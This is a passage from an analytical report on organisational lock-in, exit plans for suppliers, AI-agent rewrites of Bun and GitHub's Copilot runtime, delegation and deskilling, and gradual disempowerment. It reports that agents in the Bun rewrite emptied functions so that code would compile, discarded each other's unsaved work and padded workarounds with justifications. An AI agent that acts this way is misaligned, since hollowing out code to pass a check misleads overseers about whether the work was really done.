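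The dissatisfied company that stayed with its supplier was a utility in Canada. It learned from its first invoice that it would pay more than expected for a worse service. It terminated the contract, but had invested so much at the start that it negotiated a new one with the same supplier. A telecommunications company in Germany had become a supplier's first customer for personnel services and expected later customers to bring costs down. No others came, and it changed supplier when the contract ended.

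The one company that reported low dependence fits the idea behind exit plans least well. Its chief executive said the arrangement had not met the original expectations, but managers had no time to reconsider it, so they only updated the terms. They apparently knew they could leave, which is all an exit plan would have shown them, but they needed someone with the time and authority to ask whether they should.

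Augustin and colleagues found that companies did not regularly re-examine their decisions, and that those that left a supplier had usually reacted to a notable event. All four contracts at financial institutions in the study were extended. DORA could help a little, because it requires a bank's board to review its policy on important suppliers at least once a year. But the board can confirm every year that the bank is able to leave a supplier, and still not discuss whether the bank would be better off with another one.

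### Dependence without a supplier

These rules apply when a firm depends on somebody else. DORA treats even a technology company within the bank's own group as an outside supplier, but it doesn't require an exit plan for a system that the bank's own staff built and run. Moody's developed its own mortgage models, and changing suppliers would not have corrected the assumptions about house prices that caused its trouble. Intel owned its factories and was tied to the personal computer by a market that its own success had helped create.

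The rules only partly protect against the loss of skills. The European Commission requires financial firms to keep enough expertise to oversee their suppliers, which is less than they would need to do the work themselves. A bank might employ two people who can judge whether a fraud-screening service meets its targets and nobody who could screen a day's payments by hand. A serious test of the bank's exit plan should reveal this gap if the plan relies on bringing the work back in-house, but if it relies on another supplier, the bank can lose the skill entirely and still comply.

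Exit plans also aim to keep the present service going, which suits a regulator who wants people to be able to use their bank accounts. A firm that wants to do something different needs other preparations. It could have an excellent plan for moving its current work to a new supplier while becoming less able to change that work.

### What a firm would have to keep for an AI agent

An AI agent that has worked in an office for a year depends on its model, on instructions that staff have revised many times, and often on a memory (stored notes about past tasks that it consults before new ones). A duty to keep a way out would have to cover each part separately, because some parts are much easier to move than others.

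| Part of the agent's work | Can it move to another supplier? | What the firm should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Yes, but another model may follow them differently | Current copies outside the supplier's system |
| Memory | Usually, if the supplier exports it as readable text | The original notes, with dates and sources |
| Extra training on the firm's data | Seldom, if the model belongs to the supplier | The examples used in the training |
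| Access to other software | Only with new connections and approvals | A list of systems and permissions |
| Staff's knowledge of its mistakes | Only to the extent that staff wrote it down | A record of corrections and the reasons for them |

Many systems search their notes by converting each one into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Another model generally cannot use those numbers, so a firm that switches models effectively loses its archive unless it has kept the original text for the new system to convert.

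The Data Act may already help with some of this. It entitles cloud customers to take the data they put into a service and the data their use of it produces, but not the provider's trade secrets. Instructions a customer wrote should qualify. But a provider might argue that the way its system summarises and organises an agent's memory is a trade secret, which could leave the customer with the raw records but not the working memory.

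To test an exit, the firm could give a second system several hundred past cases and compare its decisions with the first agent's. Because the two systems could agree on a wrong answer, people who have seen neither answer should judge a sample of the cases, preferably including some where staff had overruled the first agent. They should also handle some cases without AI, which would show how long the work takes by hand and whether anyone still knows how to do it.

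There are also disputes about who owns what an agent has learned. Crimmins argues in *The enterprise agent portability problem is coming* that agents gradually record how skilled employees think, such as the order in which they ask questions and when they refer a doubtful case to someone more senior. When an employee leaves, those patterns stay with the employer. Crimmins wants systems to separate the organisation's data from the employee's methods so that employees can take their methods with them. That separation would also make it easier for a firm to change suppliers, but the firm would want to keep the methods that Crimmins thinks belong to the employee.

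If a firm copies an agent's whole memory to a new system, it may also copy a rule that made sense for a customer who has since left, or a workaround for software the firm no longer uses. The firm will then have changed its supplier but kept its old routines. A good test would therefore include a run in which the new system gets the firm's current policies and none of the old agent's notes. Where its decisions differ from those made with the notes, someone has to find out whether the notes contain useful experience or a rule that nobody would choose today.

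## Software rewritten by AI agents

Banks have to plan how they would leave a system because leaving is usually slow and expensive. Old code was long a standard example of this problem. In April 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting a program from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make, and programmers were still quoting him in 2026. That year, AI agents made some rewrites cheap enough that companies went ahead with projects they had considered unaffordable. Willison (2026) quotes the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who wrote in May that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN" and were becoming less so.

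### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun is a set of tools for building and running programs in JavaScript, the main language of the web. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Bun's developers sometimes released memory twice, used it after releasing it or forgot to release it, which made Bun leak memory or crash. Rust, another language, releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

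By 2026 Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to translate it to Rust, with no time to fix bugs or add features. He wrote that the team would never have done that. By this account, the operational commitment to Zig had become lock-in.

Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner set aside a week to see whether a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could translate it from Zig to Rust. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents went through the program to determine how long each piece of memory had to last. Sumner then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files.

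For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two reviewed it for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the writer's reasoning, and they were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code passed memory to a library that would release it a moment later, but Rust would already have released it automatically. A reviewer caught the mistake even though the code compiled and looked plausible. At peak, 64 agents worked at once.

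Two minutes into the full run, the agents began to interfere with each other's work. They shared one copy of the code, and some used commands that set aside or discarded every unsaved change in it. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, agents emptied some of the functions that wouldn't. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. Sumner generally corrected the instructions rather than the code, so that each correction applied to all the agents.

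The first complete translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors. After the agents fixed those, 972 test files still failed, and two days later only 23 did. On 14 May, 11 days after the start, every test passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged the Rust code into Bun. The AI use would have cost an outside customer about $165,000.

### After the merge

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, started running on the Rust version of Bun on 17 June, and Willison confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy. Bun's users waited longer for a stable version, which Sumner had announced for 7 July. It came out on 20 August, according to the release notes, *Bun 1.4* (2026). The previous stable release was by then 100 days old, and Piirainen, writing shortly before the release in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, called the gap the longest since 2022. The new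 version also had many new features, so the translation can't account for the whole delay.

Sumner counted 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one check in Bun added a file to a list and then confirmed the result. Zig ran this check in every version of the program, but Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users receive, so the file was never added there. The version developers use for debugging still worked.

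In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Zig's creator, Kelley (2026), asks how tests that had missed so many bugs in the old code could be relied on to check a million lines of new code. He has a stake in Zig's reputation, but he is right about the limits of the tests. They could show only that the new program behaved like the old one in the cases someone had thought to test. Sumner was also relying on Rust's compiler to catch memory errors that the tests missed, and he lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. Kelley also objects that some of the improvements had little to do with Rust. For example, he says the team could have made the program smaller in Zig.

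Using AI reduced the time needed for the rewrite more than the money. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely Orosz compares $165,000 to a year's base salary for one engineer at a mid-tier American company. Sumner's three engineers would have cost roughly three times as much in salary, before counting his own time or the later repairs. But Bun had ruled out the move because it would have meant a year without fixes or features.

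### GitHub's Copilot runtime

*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a rewrite that GitHub, the Microsoft company that hosts much of the world's code, could not have afforded before AI agents. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. The old version was in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and needed a separate program to run it. GitHub wanted a version that other companies could build directly into their products.

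Sumner had translated everything at once to avoid writing temporary code to connect the old parts to the new. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led GitHub's project, replaced one component at a time. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub shipped 135 releases during the work, so it never had to switch from the old program to the new one in a single step.

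| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
| Size | About 535,000 lines of Zig | More than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days, then 14 weeks to a stable release | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI use | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |

The two projects took about the same time if Bun's is measured up to its stable release. Toub estimated that his own share of the work took about three weeks. GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer", but Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that Toub's colleagues reviewed the code and built the connections to other programming languages. In GitHub's own tests, the new version ran three to six times as fast when used as a separate program, and even faster when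 built into another program.

The estimates of how much work the projects would have taken without AI come from the engineers who led them, whose employers both sell AI coding tools. No team did the same job by hand for comparison. But even if each estimate is double the true figure, AI still saved a lot of engineers' time.

### The old program as a test

Both projects were *ports*, meaning the new program was supposed to do what the old one did. Nobody has to decide what a port should do, because anyone can run the old program and see.

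Tests let agents work on a rewrite without asking a person. An agent changes some code, runs the test, reads the error and tries again. Bun's tests contained more than a million individual checks and were written in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version without translation. They made it easier to leave the old technology, whereas the factory tests at the computer company Leonard-Barton studied made it harder because they ran only on the company's own software. Bun's developers presumably wrote their tests to catch bugs, without planning to leave Zig.

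An even stricter test is possible when a program's output is easy to compare. Willison quotes a developer who used AI to port part of a JavaScript engine, producing 25,000 lines of Rust in about two weeks. The developer required the old and new versions to give byte-for-byte identical output and found no regressions. He estimated that the port would have taken him several months by hand.

Other projects have used looser tests. In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) translated OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python, and judged each round of improvements by the new agent's scores on public benchmarks. A high score would show that the new agent can do the benchmark's tasks, but not that it could replace the original without customers noticing.

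Orosz thinks a company that wants to repeat Bun's result needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, extremely thorough tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work. Money is the easiest of these to find. Many of the organisations that most want to replace their old code would struggle with the other two, because their experts have retired and their programs have few tests.

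### Old code in banks and government

Microsoft advertised a job with the long-term goal of one engineer converting a million lines of code in a month. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, the software researcher Arie van Deursen calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a program of several million lines within months. He worries because he knows board members in government and finance who would love to believe that claim.

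Sumner rewrote 535,000 lines in 11 days, which is faster than Microsoft's target, so the speed required is no longer a reason to call the idea naive. At Bun's price per line, the AI fees for translating Wisconsin's 8.6 million lines of unemployment code would be under $3 million. The difficult part would be showing that the new program pays the right people the right amounts.

A benefits office without good tests could create them by running a year of past claims through both the old and new programs and investigating every difference. Suppose it compares a million payments and 99.9% match. The remaining thousand could come from errors in the new program or unnoticed errors in the old one, so someone who knows the law would have to review them. The comparison would also miss any rule that no claim had triggered that year. Rules for recessions may go unused for a decade, yet errors in those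 payments would do the most harm.

Engineer's Codex, though enthusiastic about rewrites, warns that agents miss this kind of hidden behaviour in an old system. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, likewise lists old systems with undocumented connections and unwritten business rules among the tasks that agents handle badly. Some of the limits he describes may already have changed, since he finished the paper just before Sumner merged the Rust code, but even a more capable model has no access to a rule that only a retired employee knows.

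The finished rewrites that Sumner, Toub and Engineer's Codex describe were all at technology companies. None converted a COBOL system at a bank or public agency, so we can't tell from them how well such a conversion would go. Better evidence would come from an office that ran its old and new systems side by side for several months and published how often they disagreed and which was right. A vendor's count of translated lines would be very weak evidence.

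### What a port leaves in place

A port keeps the old program's behaviour, including some of its mistakes. Bun's Zig code had a small counting error in the part that stores file names, which did no harm because the limit on the number of names was so high. The agents copied the error and accidentally lowered the limit from 8.4 million names to about 270,000. Some projects then reached the limit, and Bun crashed.

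The design usually survives as well. Liu (2026), in *My Thoughts on Bun's Rust Rewrite*, argues that Zig had shaped Bun's architecture and how it organises data. Sumner deliberately kept the architecture so that his colleagues would recognise the code and could keep maintaining it. This kept their knowledge of the code useful, but the team had not yet gained all of Rust's benefits. About 4% of the new code was still in sections where Rust's compiler can't fully check how the program uses memory. In a forum discussion of Kelley's post, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a commenter objected that the $165,000 had not paid for a finished rewrite, because the team would have to spend more to turn the result into normal Rust.

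Data and customers' expectations limit a new program too. In *Making the migration affordable*, Downie (2026) recalls moving a blogging program to a newer technology in 2017. Old web addresses and users' existing passwords still had to work, and readers' news feeds had to keep updating. AI could have written the code faster, but the new program would have had to meet the same requirements.

Customers may also depend on behaviour that nobody promised them. In エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese developer describes four places where existing programs broke after an upgrade from Bun 1.3 to 1.4. One program had a settings file with missing quotation marks, which the old version accepted and the new one rejected. The breaks were easy to fix, and the developer blames the new release's stricter rules, not the change of programming language. But Bun has 22 million downloads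 a month, so even a small change can create work for many people.

In regulated industries, someone also has to approve the new code, so a bank could translate a program in two weeks and then spend a year getting permission to use it. Klotz notes that firms have few established ways to document AI-written software for auditors, and that the makers of AI coding tools disclaim responsibility for mistakes.

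Technical systems were already the easiest part of a capability to change in Leonard-Barton's ranking, and AI has made changing them easier still. A faithful port of a state's unemployment system could not have paid benefits under Congress's wage formula at launch, because the old system couldn't. The port would have helped only if programmers could then add the formula more quickly.

### What agents add

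The tools that make old code easier to replace also make new code easier to produce, and someone has to maintain it. Piirainen counted the changes to Bun in the month before its August release. An automated account called robobun had made about 15,800, and Sumner 790. More than 5,000 proposed changes were waiting for a decision. Piirainen was a frustrated user, and a long queue doesn't prove that the code is bad, since many of the proposals may have been duplicates or minor fixes. But Sumner himself wrote that most proposals now came from "Claude prompting Claude", which produces code faster than people can read it.

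Some companies have started with code that no person wrote. In *Harness Engineering*, OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a team of three engineers, later seven, had produced a program of about a million lines in five months without typing any of the code. OpenAI estimated that this took a tenth of the usual time. The code is "optimized first for Codex's legibility" (Codex is OpenAI's coding agent), according to a passage quoted in a forum discussion of the report. One commenter asked how a human engineer would understand the program well enough to fix it when it broke.

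Experiments can test whether agents make their own code harder to change. Researchers can ask an agent to build a program and then extend it over many rounds, without revealing the later requirements at the start. If each extension takes more work than a similar one did earlier, or breaks more of what already worked, the agent's early choices are closing off later ones. A single port can't test this, because the old program already defines what the new one must do. Bun's next few years will be more informative, although Anthropic can spend far more on maintaining it than most companies could.

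By making code cheaper to write, AI also changes what companies are willing to maintain. Engineer's Codex reports that the online shopping company Shopify is replacing the shared code behind its mobile apps with two separate versions, one for iPhones and one for Android. Shopify expects better performance and will no longer have to keep up with someone else's framework. But it will have to make many future changes twice, which it can afford only as long as AI stays cheap and good at the work.

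Klotz's main argument is that building software with AI makes a firm less dependent on its supplier than renting software does. A firm that rents its accounting or sales software finds it hard to switch, because its data and its staff's habits fit that product. If it uses AI to build its own version, it relies on an AI company to write and maintain the code, but it owns that code and can take it to any of several companies that sell similar models. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude within about seven months supports this argument, at least where competitors are ready.

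Klotz is more cautious about the savings. By a common rule of thumb, 60 to 80% of a program's lifetime cost comes after development. If development accounts for 30% and AI cuts that by 90%, the total falls by only 27%, unless AI also makes the program cheaper to run and maintain, which Klotz expects to some extent. He therefore recommends building simple internal tools and programs that set a firm apart from its competitors, but still buying core banking systems and other heavily regulated software. His argument is conceptual, and he says nobody has yet tested it on firms' actual decisions.

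Being able to change AI suppliers doesn't help much if the firm can't use any suitable model. According to Orosz, American export controls made Fable, the model used to port Bun, unavailable for a time in mid-2026. Bun's developers could still read their code because it closely resembled the Zig code they had written themselves, whereas no one at GitHub had read all 800,000 lines.

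## Whether AI-run operations would close options before anyone notices

Code that nobody has read can contain thousands of unnoticed choices. The agents that rewrote GitHub's software had to reproduce an existing program, which limited what they could choose. An agent that schedules deliveries or picks suppliers has no old program to match, and its choices could gradually commit a firm to a course that its leaders never discussed.

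The argument that this will happen has six steps:

1. AI systems make a growing share of an organisation's operating decisions.
2. Many of those decisions leave something durable behind, such as code, a contract or a lost skill.
3. What they leave behind makes it more attractive to carry on than to change course.
4. Nobody has the job of comparing the present course with the alternatives.
5. Competitors punish an organisation that slows down to look.
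6. Strategic options therefore close before the people responsible for strategy notice.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over economies, cultures and governments without any sudden takeover by AI. In their view, these systems serve people partly because they depend on human work, and people lose that source of influence as AI replaces the work.

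Kulveit and colleagues describe both the growing share of decisions made by AI and the pressure from competitors. They also describe part of the second step, because they expect "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop building human skills that they think AI will soon replace. They explain, too, why people may fail to notice the change or to act together against it. The third step comes from theorists of path dependence. The fourth is an inference from Alfred Kahn's example of the railway at Ithaca, where travellers never faced the choice of whether to keep the line. Kulveit and colleagues write about whole societies, so applying their conclusion to one organisation's strategic options is also an inference.

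Their point about human work does carry over to a single firm. Intel's DRAM managers had a business at stake, so they noticed that they were losing factory space and complained to senior management. An AI system that allocated the wafers by the same rule would have had no business of its own to defend, so senior managers might never have heard a complaint.

### How much AI already decides

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how much of its own work Claude does. In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions, according to the stock market filing covered in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude also led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. "Leads" means that Claude can complete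 most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise it (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*), and none of the work was fully autonomous.

Anthropic sells Claude and was about to sell its own shares, so an outside check would help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provided one in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

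An AI company probably delegates more to AI than most companies do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers a wider group of about 235,000 people, who used Claude Code in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. The study left out automated runs with no person present, where AI probably decides more.

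People still seem to set the strategy under this division of labour, but many of the commitments that later caused trouble in older organisations were matters of execution. Connecticut's unemployment system could not pay a four-digit weekly benefit, presumably because a programmer once chose a field width without planning for a pandemic.

People may also be handing over more of the planning. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Beyond research work, Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations with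 Claude.

These figures make the first step hard to deny for software, but an insurer or a hospital could be far behind. To find out, someone would have to sample the organisation's durable commitments, such as supplier contracts and software changes, and count how many a person had considered before they took effect.

### Why people might keep delegating as results get worse

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* offers a formula for how delegation could reinforce itself. The utility of delegating is

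U = P(n)/C + rn

where P is the quality of the outcome, C is the effort the user puts in, n is the number of people who delegate, and r is what each user gains from each additional person doing the same. Such a gain could come from shared instructions, or from colleagues who expect everyone to work at the same pace. In Brian Arthur's original equation, the technology's own quality stayed fixed. Here it falls as more people delegate, because undetected errors spread and people become worse at judging the results. The formula has quality falling from the start, although the accompanying text allows it to rise at first.

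The table shows an invented example. The last row is an alternative in which a user checks everything and gains nothing from what others do.

| | Quality | Effort | Gain from others | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating when hardly anyone else does | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Delegating when most people do | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Checking everything | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.5 |

Quality has dropped by a third, but each user's utility has gone up, so nobody has a reason to stop delegating. Without the gain from others, delegation at the lower quality would be worth only 1.2, and people would go back to checking. In this example, the gain has to exceed 0.3 for people to keep delegating at the lower quality.

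The paper calls the outcome a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by delegating but everyone would be better off if all held back. The formula alone doesn't produce that result. Utility for the users in the table rises from 1.8 to 2.2, and they would start checking again if it fell below 1.5. The model needs a further assumption to produce a dilemma, such as that careful workers lose time to their colleagues' errors. Otherwise, most of the harm falls on people the formula doesn't count, such as customers who receive the worse work.

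The paper treats lock-in as avoidable. A lasting minority of users who check their results could prevent it, and so could an institution that requires people to disclose their use of AI and document their sources. The argument is theoretical, and the paper offers no data to support it. An organisation could test it by auditing a random sample of its AI-assisted work every month. The model fits if people keep delegating more as the audited quality falls, but not if they cut back when errors increase.

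### Whether people can still do the work

An organisation that wants to stop using AI needs staff who can still do the work without it. Researchers have measured this ability directly in medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial, so they still did some examinations without AI. The researchers compared these unaided examinations in the three months before and after the system arrived.

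Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without AI, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so the true drop could be small or large.

The doctors may have come to rely on the marks on the screen, which is the obvious explanation, but the study only compared two periods, and other things changed between them. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors were much busier. They also found adenomas in only 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, below the earlier unaided rate. Lost skill could explain this too, if the AI made up for only part of the loss, but so could the heavier workload or a healthier group of patients. The 19 doctors were also highly experienced, and three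 months is a short time to lose a skill.

A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then compare the two groups' detection rates when neither uses it. If detection fell only among the doctors who had used AI, the AI would be the likely cause.

Whatever caused the drop, the doctors would have had trouble noticing it. They averaged only 34 unaided examinations each in the second period. At the old rate, a doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients, and at the new rate in about eight. The drop showed up only because the trial still included examinations without AI and somebody added up the results. A hospital that used AI for every patient would have had no unaided examinations to compare.

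Some skills also matter more than others as a fallback. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, knowledge of the task mattered more than a background in programming. People in software jobs reached a verified success in about 30% of their sessions, and everyone else in about 26%. Sessions led by novices succeeded 15% of the time by the same measure, against 28 to 33% for people with at least an intermediate grasp of the subject. A model produced these ratings from the transcripts, without data on what happened to the work afterwards. Still, they suggest that a firm would lose little if its accountants forgot how to program. If it stopped training accountants because it expected AI to replace them, it would get less out of the AI and have fewer people able to judge an alternative.

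### Whether AI systems stick to their own choices

One of the strongest replies to the argument is that an AI system is easier to redirect than a workforce. It has no career or professional pride invested in the old way of working. Leonard-Barton thought values were the hardest part of a capability to change, but a company can give software new instructions in seconds.

Experiments partly support this reply. In the 1970s, the psychologist Barry Staw found that people who had chosen a failing investment put more money into it than people who had not chosen it. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested language models on a similar two-stage investment task in 6,500 trials. In the 4,000 trials where a model decided alone or advised someone else, it mostly weighed costs and benefits sensibly and showed little of the tendency Staw had found.

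Groups behaved differently, escalating their commitment in 99.2% of trials when the models deliberated as equals and in 46.2% when one model had authority over another. In another scenario, which put the model under heavy personal and organisational pressure, it gave the failing division an average of 69% of the money.

The group results come from only 500 trials of one artificial task, using 2025 models, but they matter because companies increasingly run agents in teams. A firm could check its own agents by giving two copies of an agent the same evidence about a struggling project and telling only one that it had started the project. If that copy is more likely to continue the project, the agent favours its own past choices.

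Longer trials of AI-run businesses have so far revealed a different weakness, which is that even the best models sometimes fail. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models manage a simulated vending machine, each starting with $500. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. Yet every model had runs that failed, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order.

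In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let Claude run a small real shop in its office for about a month, and the shop lost money. An employee asked why Claude gave staff a discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claude announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. In a second phase, Anthropic added another AI agent as chief executive. That agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused.

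The vending machine failures look more like forgetfulness than lock-in. The discounts are closer to Leonard-Barton's recidivism, in which a project returns to what the firm already does. The second phase also suggests that an AI supervisor can share the habits it is supposed to correct. Models have since become much better at long tasks, so the losses are weak evidence of how a shop would do in late 2026.

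Neither trial was designed to show whether an AI-run business can abandon a strategy that used to work. To test that, researchers would have to let the business succeed for some months and then change the market, perhaps by making its best-selling product obsolete. They could then compare how long AI and human managers took to respond.

### What executives believe they could change

Flanigan (2026), in *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core*, reports a survey of 542 American executives and other decision-makers whose organisations pay for AI. In early 2026, 89% thought they could switch AI suppliers within four weeks, and 13% thought they could do it in a day. Two-thirds had already tried to switch. Of those, 42% said the move went smoothly, and 58% said it failed or took much more effort than expected. Flanigan's employer, Zapier, commissioned the survey and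 sells software that makes it easier to swap AI models, so it benefits if executives worry about switching.

About 38% of all respondents had been through a difficult or failed switch, but only 11% doubted that they could manage one in four weeks. So at least seven in ten of those who had struggled still thought four weeks was enough. These executives may be overconfident, having learned nothing from the experience, or their difficult moves may have been over within a month.

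The survey report gives no figures for how long the moves took, and we would need them to tell these apart. A better survey would collect an estimate before each move and record the date the last process stopped using the old supplier. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude took about seven months, though few companies face the same security reviews.

The same survey counts against the claim that nobody compares the alternatives. Of the organisations surveyed, 47% had a team to evaluate and manage AI suppliers, 44% used several suppliers at once and 42% had contingency plans. Four in five respondents were at least a little concerned about depending on particular suppliers, so most of these executives had noticed that kind of dependence.

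However, such a team compares one AI supplier with another, so it has no particular reason to ask whether the firm should still be in the same business or do the work differently. BCG, a consultancy, lists several warning signs of what it calls cognitive lock-in, including that teams start to shape strategy around what the model does well. A supplier team could do its job perfectly and never notice this. BCG sells advice on the problem and offers no data on how often it happens.

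### Records and estimates on request

People who run operations seldom write down why they chose one option over another, whereas an AI system can keep a full record of its actions. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. According to Reuters, the company screened every action before an agent carried it out, more than a billion that month, and blocked about one in 47,000. No person could read a billion entries, but a firm with such records could use another AI system to search them for every contract with a penalty for leaving, or every program that works with only one supplier's product.

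AI can also estimate what an alternative would cost, and often try it. In the competency trap example, the manager kept choosing routine A because the firm had no experience with routine B and learning it was expensive. If agents do the work, the firm can have a second group of agents run routine B on copies of the same cases for a few weeks. Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun, which his team would never have attempted by hand, began as a one-week experiment. If such trials become common, AI-run operations could keep more options open than human-run ones did.

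This is a serious objection, because many options go unexamined only because examining them costs too much. But the records help only if somebody asks the right question. Screening individual actions catches an agent that tries to delete a database, but it wouldn't stop a hundred sensible purchases that together commit a firm to one kind of equipment, just as no single order for wagons settled the railway gauge. Moody's repeatedly updated its mortgage models without questioning their main assumptions, and better records would probably not have changed that. Estimates for untried options can also be badly wrong, so a firm should occasionally carry out such an option and compare the actual cost with the estimate.

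The fourth step of the argument therefore describes something organisations can change. A firm could make one person responsible for listing its main strategic options every year and estimating the cost and time needed to take up each one. AI makes that job cheaper. The list would also provide the evidence the argument lacks. If options regularly closed while the list still showed them as open, the argument would be right that leaders notice too late. It would be wrong, at least for firms that keep such a list, if the list usually showed the cost rising early enough for leaders to act.

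### How much competitors leave room for

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to discourage such precautions, because keeping people closely involved makes an organisation slower and more expensive to run. Some AI companies seem to feel this pressure themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the leading figures calling for a slowdown in September 2026. Anthropic also wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if AI developers coordinated their pace. A company that thought it could safely slow down alone would have less need to persuade others to slow down too.

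Yet competition rarely takes away all of an organisation's slack. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing power for safety, by a conservative count, while competing fiercely with other companies. Reviewing strategic options is different work, but it would probably cost a typical firm much less than 6% of its budget. Benefits offices don't compete for claimants, so if they fail to examine their options, the cause is more likely to be their budgets or habits.

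European banks could show how strong the competitive pressure is, since they have to write and test plans for leaving their important suppliers. If they lose business to comparable banks elsewhere that skip this work, the pressure is as strong as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. If any loss is too small to detect, firms have more room to consider alternatives than Kulveit and colleagues assume.

### How institutions respond

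In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, although people have historically also interpreted what was happening to them, organised and fought back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects skilled professionals who lose work to AI to organise better than earlier workers did. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions.

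This weakens any claim that options will close everywhere in the same way and without opposition. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so the two sides make different predictions about timing. Jedlička is right about institutions if workers and voters still win changes in industries that AI has already largely taken over, while success only where employers still depend on human labour would support Kulveit and colleagues.

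Institutions can also close options. Jedlička mentions the Gauge Act of 1846, by which the British parliament settled a long conflict between railway companies in favour of Stephenson's gauge. The Act made a broader gauge even harder to adopt. His criticism supports the argument on path dependence, which he counts among the mechanisms that gradual scenarios neglect. He expects early choices about how to train and govern AI to leave lasting "foundational imprints" on later systems.

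Resistance inside organisations can be much less visible than a strike. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models doctors who use AI where it saves them time but don't change how they work. For example, a doctor who uses software that listens to consultations and writes the notes gets home earlier. To treat more patients, the clinic would have to change its appointment schedule, which one doctor can't do alone.

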